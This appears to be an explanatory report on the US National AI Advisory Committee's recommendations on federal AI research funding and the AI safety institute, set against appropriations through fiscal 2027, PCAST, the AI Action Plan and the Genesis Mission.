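The House members asked appropriators to fund NIST's AI work fully in fiscal 2027. House appropriators instead proposed cutting NIST by $160 million, to around $1 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). Those figures fit NIST's whole budget less well than its main research account, which received about $1.25 billion in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) shows that the Senate's version was still a committee draft on November 12, 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year.

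### Attempts to put the institute into law

The committee came closest to influencing legislation with the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorized the institute. Four senators from both parties introduced the bill in April 2024, and NAIAC's year-two report welcomed the sponsors' citation of its work as a foundation. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, and in a draft from the same month the committee was starting again with a new administration.

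On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously advanced a similar bill that would write the institute into law and authorize $20 million a year for it through fiscal 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the institute needed. The committee's chairman also favored a higher figure and promised to work on it later.

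A detailed estimate from NAIAC, a panel of AI experts, would have helped uncertain lawmakers like Obernolte choose between $20 million and $100 million, but the committee had passed up four chances to provide one. Even a $100 million authorization would not have bound the appropriators, who had kept the institute's funding at a tenth of that amount.

On the same day, the House committee advanced bills that would direct NIST to support standards for identifying the origin of digital content and to run a voluntary program to track flaws in AI systems. Both tasks resemble ones that NAIAC suggested for the institute in December 2023. If Congress passes the bills without new appropriations, both will draw on the same $55 million.

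### The institute under its new names

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on June 3, 2025, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported. It stayed at NIST and became the AI industry's main government contact for testing. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, approved of the center's focus on security and model evaluation and said lawmakers now had to give it enough resources and authority.

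In the fall of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as part of a wider change in federal terminology. According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

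The government hired a director for the institute in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was also running the institute. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could now soften findings to suit the AI industry, while others think closer ties to the President could bring the institute more money. In 2023 NAIAC had argued for funding the institute partly because it belonged to a "neutral, independent federal agency", and reporting to the White House weakens that argument.

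The Associated Press also reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI safety had ceased. However, the institute still has some public output. NIST lists newer material under the institute's latest name, including guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing. NIST is also taking comments until February 22, 2027, on draft methods for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. These tests involve people as well as models, so they are a small step toward the kind of evaluation the committee said was missing.

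## Funding for AI in science and the advice to the Trump administration

NAIAC also asked for money to help scientists in other fields, such as biology and physics, use AI in their research. It published two papers on the subject in May 2024 and returned to it in the January 2025 draft report for the incoming Trump administration. None of the three documents gives an amount for this funding.

### The May 2024 recommendations

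A chemist might have 10,000 candidate materials for a battery and enough money to test 100. An AI model trained on earlier results can rank the candidates, so the chemist can test the most promising ones first and use the results to improve the ranking. NAIAC's *Harnessing AI for Scientific Progress* (2024) said AI could speed up research this way across many fields. Its main example was AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The committee blamed slow adoption elsewhere on the cost of building models, a lack of good data and a shortage of people trained in both AI and another science.

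The heading of the first recommendation calls for "sustained funding and investment in AI in science", but the text below is almost entirely about training. The committee wanted a national strategy to update scientific training and curricula for established researchers as well as students. It suggested NSF, the National Institutes of Health, the Energy Department and DARPA as possible funders. The money could go to graduate traineeships, summer schools, NSF's AI institutes and fellowships for senior scientists.

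The committee included NSF's IGERT traineeships among the "existing mechanisms" it recommended, although NSF had replaced them with a similar program about ten years earlier. It recommended them again in January 2025. The mistake barely weakens the case for training, but budget officials could not have added money to IGERT.

The second recommendation was to commission an assessment of what scientists needed beyond the National AI Research Resource. The resource would offer general computing power and data, but some fields need special equipment or models. A biologist, for example, might need a "self-driving lab", where AI chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. The committee suggested that NSF, the White House science office and the National Academy of Sciences do the assessment and propose a plan for building what was missing. It also called for ways to measure how much AI contributes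 to scientific progress.

Asking for an assessment first was reasonable because the committee did not know what each field needed. It also left the judgment to others, which was useful because four of the paper's six contributors worked for AI companies. Two of those companies, Microsoft and Amazon, rent out computing power.

Still, NAIAC could have asked for a more useful assessment, one that included budget scenarios. It cited the 2023 report of a panel that sets priorities for American particle physics as a guide to gaps and resources. That panel had ranked projects under two budget scenarios, so officials could see what they would lose with less money.

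### The findings on science and medicine

The committee made a broader case for public money in NAIAC's *Enhancing AI’s Positive Impact on Science and Medicine* (2024), which drew on an April 2024 briefing by five experts from universities, government and the drug industry. It contains four findings:

- People should treat AI as part of a larger system. A hospital's results depend on how staff fit a tool into patient care as well as on the model.
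- AI projects need people from fields such as sociology, law and economics, and from communities that AI developers often leave out.
- Open-source models and open data can speed up medical research, so they need "heightened public investment", along with public computing power.
- Scientists also need common standards, ways to combine models, and better methods of asking people for consent to use their data.

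In its third finding, the most relevant to research budgets, the committee argued that AI companies were publishing less of their work and that companies like Meta had far more computing power than public research universities. It called the National AI Research Resource "a strong start" and said the government should do more.

As evidence of a decline in publishing, the committee cited Surya Ganguli, a Stanford physicist who spoke at the briefing, and an article about Google holding back research until it had a product. Both are relevant, but neither measures the whole industry. The committee also cited a study of information-sharing among scientists, but it dates from about 2011 and is too old to show a recent decline.

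NIST's *NAIAC*, an archive list from January 2025, places the findings among the committee's "non-decisional documents" and the recommendations paper under reports. The findings therefore had less formal weight, and the recommendations paper did not repeat their call for more open science.

### The President's science council on the same subject

A month earlier, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of 28 outside experts under President Biden, had addressed many of the same topics. Biden requested its report, *Supercharging Research* (2024), in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The report's five recommendations cover shared computing and models, access to federal data, research partnerships, responsible use, and new ways for scientists to work with AI.

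PCAST was more specific about money, although its recommendations do not include a dollar figure either. It wanted the government to fully fund the National AI Research Resource and expand it to the scale proposed by the resource's planning task force, which had published a cost estimate of $2.6 billion over six years. NAIAC's proposed assessment would still have had to produce such an estimate.

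The two groups also differed on the role of industry. PCAST wrote that the boundary between federally funded and private research was "hazy" and suggested that agencies find new ways to work with companies. In January 2025, NAIAC put more emphasis on problems that companies don't work on.

Some NAIAC members were in contact with PCAST. PCAST's presentation slides list three of them, Paula Goldman, David Danks and Liz O'Sullivan, alongside White House officials and others. Danks also contributed to both of NAIAC's May papers. These connections could explain some of the overlap, but they do not show which group influenced the other. When it announced the PCAST report, the White House called the council "the sole body of advisors from outside the federal government" that makes science and technology policy recommendations to the President, although Congress had given NAIAC much the same job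 for AI.

### The January 2025 draft

NAIAC met online on January 28, 2025, eight days after Trump's second inauguration, to vote on a 20-page draft report covering ten subjects, including jobs, schools, health and policing. NAIAC's agenda (2025) set aside 50 minutes for deliberation and the vote. The committee approved the draft, and its chair, Miriam Vogel, called it "the start of a dialog" with the administration, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025). Vogel said the committee knew many of the new officials, who had been involved with it since it began.

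For science, NAIAC proposed a federal AI funding strategy. The government would first review its science agencies' AI investments, then give one coordinating body the job of "establishing and expanding funding priorities" across them. The agencies NAIAC listed were NSF, NIST, the National Institutes of Health, the Departments of Energy, Transportation and Agriculture, and the Defense Department, including DARPA. The committee wanted the money to support AI expertise in more sciences, better testing of AI systems, computing and data for discovery, and graduate training.

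A review across agencies could find gaps and duplicated work. If three agencies were each building a model to predict the properties of new materials, for example, they might save money by sharing one. But the committee did not say what the reviewers should measure. Counting grants would show how much each agency spends, but not whether the money produced discoveries. The committee also assumed part of the answer by asking the coordinating body to expand priorities before anyone had done the review.

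NAIAC also did not explain how the new arrangement would differ from the existing one. The Interagency Committee already had the job of coordinating AI research across agencies. If it was doing the job badly, NAIAC could have said why and suggested a remedy, such as giving the committee a say over agencies' budget requests. A second coordinating body with no more power than the first would probably run into the same problems.

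### The appeal to Trump's first term

NAIAC presented the draft as a continuation of policies from Trump's first term. In footnotes, it connected its advice on science and other national priorities to his February 2019 executive order on AI, which directed agencies to invest in AI research. It also cited his fiscal 2021 budget request, which would have raised nondefense AI spending. The committee linked its support for public-private partnerships to the 2019 edition of the Strategic Plan. It also suggested appointing a chief technology officer, a post Trump had given to Kratsios, now his science adviser.

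Citing the 2021 request as a precedent was a sensible way to approach a new administration, but the precedent was weaker than it looked because the request proposed more money for AI research while cutting NSF's overall budget. An official could follow it by moving money from other sciences into AI, which would hurt a plan to spread AI across those sciences. The committee did not address that possibility.

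The draft also kept some advice that was unlikely to appeal to Trump, such as building on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Trump had revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, according to a U.S. Code note on CustomsMobile, a legal reference site. FedScoop wrote after the vote that it was not yet clear how receptive he would be to the advice.

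No final version appears to have followed. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the committee had approved a "draft report", and the law firm Akin Gump used the same term two weeks after the vote, in *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The available text is still labeled "pre-decisional". Because the committee voted to approve the draft, it is reasonable to treat it as the committee's position, although officials could regard it as unfinished.

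### Do companies neglect valuable AI research?

The committee's main argument for the science strategy was that some problems matter a great deal to society but offer companies too little profit. It used the argument again in a section on "AI for the American people", where it called for "public AI" systems to serve needs that the market does not meet. The full argument has four premises, and the committee stated only the first two:

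1. Some AI research would benefit the public by more than it costs, but a company could not collect enough of that benefit to make a profit.
2. Companies will therefore do too little of it.
3. Universities, charities and other funders will not make up the difference.
4. Federal agencies can find this research and pay for it at a reasonable cost.

If all four are true, the government should pay. The first is easy to accept. Suppose an AI model that detects crop disease would cost $20 million to develop and save farmers $100 million. If most farmers could not afford it, the developer might earn only $5 million. Facing a $15 million loss, it would drop the project, even though the public would have gained $80 million overall.

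The second premise has important exceptions, including AlphaFold, the committee's favorite example. Google DeepMind, a company, built AlphaFold and gave away its predictions. Companies sometimes do this kind of work to attract researchers, show off their technology or prepare for later products. But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on a public database of protein structures that scientists had built over decades, largely with government money. That suggests a narrower case for federal funding, in which the government pays for data and basic research that companies can then use.

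Free access can also end when a company sees a commercial use. Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 but at first withheld the code, which it later released for noncommercial use. This example supports the committee's concern about openness better than the committee's general claim about missing incentives does.

The committee did not provide the evidence needed to support the third premise. In 2022, Schmidt Futures, the charity of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, had announced $148 million for fellowships to train scientists in AI. NAIAC wanted the government to fund similar training. One charity cannot train scientists in every field, but an estimate of the remaining gap would have helped Congress decide how much funding to add.

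As for the fourth, agencies such as NSF have long experience in choosing research projects. Choosing the right problems would be harder, and NAIAC did not name any. It suggested that the administration announce a list of problems at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and a major project to solve one of them. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit was mainly about American leadership and the dangers of too much regulation.

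The most obvious objection to this argument is that private companies spend so much on AI that a few billion dollars from the government might seem unnecessary. In 2025 and 2026 the largest American technology companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centers and chips for AI. The official estimate of federal AI research spending in fiscal 2025 was $4.19 billion.

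However, most of that private money goes to building and running services that companies expect to sell. Spending on a new data center for chatbots does not fund data collection on a rare disease. The boom can make such work more expensive, because universities compete with companies for chips and researchers. The size of private spending is therefore a poor guide to whether companies neglect a particular problem.

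Private investment changes what the government needs to buy. A biologist can now use a commercial model that would once have been far too expensive for any university to build. The remaining needs are more likely to be data, laboratory experiments, trained people and access to computing power. The committee's requests covered most of these, so its proposals were better than its argument. The argument treated private investment mainly as a sign of what was missing.

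### Groups that proposed a total

None of the first-year report, the May 2024 papers or the January 2025 draft proposes a total for federal AI research funding. Three other groups proposed one, each with a mandate that was less specialized in AI or shorter-lived than NAIAC's.

In June 2020, during Trump's first term, his science advisory council, PCAST, recommended increasing federal AI research funding tenfold over ten years. That would raise nondefense spending from roughly $1 billion to about $10 billion a year by 2030, growth of about 26 percent a year. NAIAC's draft for the second Trump administration cites several first-term policies but not this target.

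The National Security Commission on AI was more ambitious. Its final report, in March 2021, recommended doubling nondefense AI research funding every year, from about $1 billion in fiscal 2021 to $32 billion in 2026. The President's nondefense request for 2026 was roughly $2.2 billion, or 7 percent of the commission's target.

In May 2024, the same month as NAIAC's science papers, a bipartisan group of four senators led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, proposed raising annual spending on nondefense "AI innovation" to at least $32 billion as soon as possible. They took the figure from the commission, but "AI innovation" is broader than research, so the two totals are not fully comparable.

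These targets also had weaknesses. Doubling a budget five times in a row is a simple schedule, but it is not based on a list of projects, and agencies might struggle to find enough good ones so quickly. Congress did not come close to the commission's target. Still, the senators could repeat the commission's figure three years later, whereas NAIAC called for "sustained" and "heightened" funding without giving a number.

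### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for investment in automated laboratories, better scientific data sets, basic research on AI and new ways of testing AI systems. It also called for federally funded researchers to disclose the data they use to train models, unless the data are proprietary or sensitive. The plan supported open models and wider access to computing power for universities. It did not include dollar amounts for any of these proposals.

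Several of these ideas resemble NAIAC's. The committee had mentioned self-driving labs in 2024 and had asked for open data and public computing. But PCAST and many scientists were making similar recommendations, and there is no evidence that the administration took the ideas from the committee. The plan also lacks the most distinctive part of NAIAC's science proposal, a review of AI spending across the agencies.

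In November 2025 Trump went further with an executive order for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data and use them to build AI for science. The order directed the department to identify at least 20 important scientific challenges and the President's science adviser to help align other agencies' work with the mission. This is closer to what NAIAC had in mind, since it combines a list of problems with some coordination. But the idea may not have come from the committee, because the department had already been developing a similar program, which NAIAC mentioned in its draft.

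NSF also made an award related to the committee's finding on open science. In August 2025 it announced $75 million for the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI to build open models for scientists, and the chipmaker Nvidia added $77 million. The project helps fill a gap the committee had described, but it also shows that a company will sometimes help pay for open research. Nvidia benefits when more scientists use AI because many of them use its chips.

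### NSF and Energy Department budgets

The administration supported AI but proposed cutting the budgets of some agencies that fund it. For fiscal 2026 the President requested about $3.9 billion for NSF, less than half its roughly $9 billion budget in 2025. He also proposed cutting the Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds much of the national laboratories' basic research, from $8.2 billion to $7.1 billion.

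Congress rejected most of these cuts. It gave NSF $8.75 billion, a reduction of about 3 percent, and raised the Office of Science's budget to $8.4 billion. These figures are for all the research the two agencies fund. NSF receives most of its research money in a single account and decides how much goes to AI, so its AI budget could rise while its total falls.

For fiscal 2027 the President again proposed a cut at NSF, and Congress had not finished the funding bill by mid-November 2026. Overall research funding would fall that year, but the $5 billion that Kratsios announced for AI in science exceeds the official estimate for all federal AI research in 2025. Either AI research funding is set to grow very quickly, or the $5 billion includes spending that the official accounts leave out, such as equipment.

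Such a shift could satisfy a request for more AI funding and still work against the committee's aims. The proposals in its science papers depended on healthy research in other fields. For example, biologists must supply and check the data for a model that predicts protein shapes. If the government pays for AI by cutting biology funding, scientists will have better tools but fewer experiments in which to use them.

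### The committee since January 2025

There is no public sign that NAIAC has met since the January 2025 vote. An April 2025 notice in the Federal Register (2025) invited nominations for the committee and several other advisory bodies, and NIST was still accepting them in July 2026. The committee's web page does not name any current members but gives an email address for requesting a list.

The committee may have very few members left. The original members' terms would have ended in April 2025 unless the Commerce Department reappointed them. The four newer members, Aneesh Chopra, Christopher Howard, Angie Cooper and Beth Cobert, joined in September 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024). They could therefore serve until September 2027. The department may have added or removed members since then without much publicity.

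In its call for nominations, NIST says members "may also be asked" for recommendations on topics in the AI Action Plan. The committee had hoped to shape the new administration's priorities, but under this arrangement it would comment on priorities the administration had already chosen.

Trump has meanwhile revived the other panel, PCAST. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) announced its first members of his second term on March 25, 2026, fourteen months after he took office. A gap in appointments therefore does not always mean the end of an advisory body, but in the meantime the President can turn to PCAST for advice on AI research.
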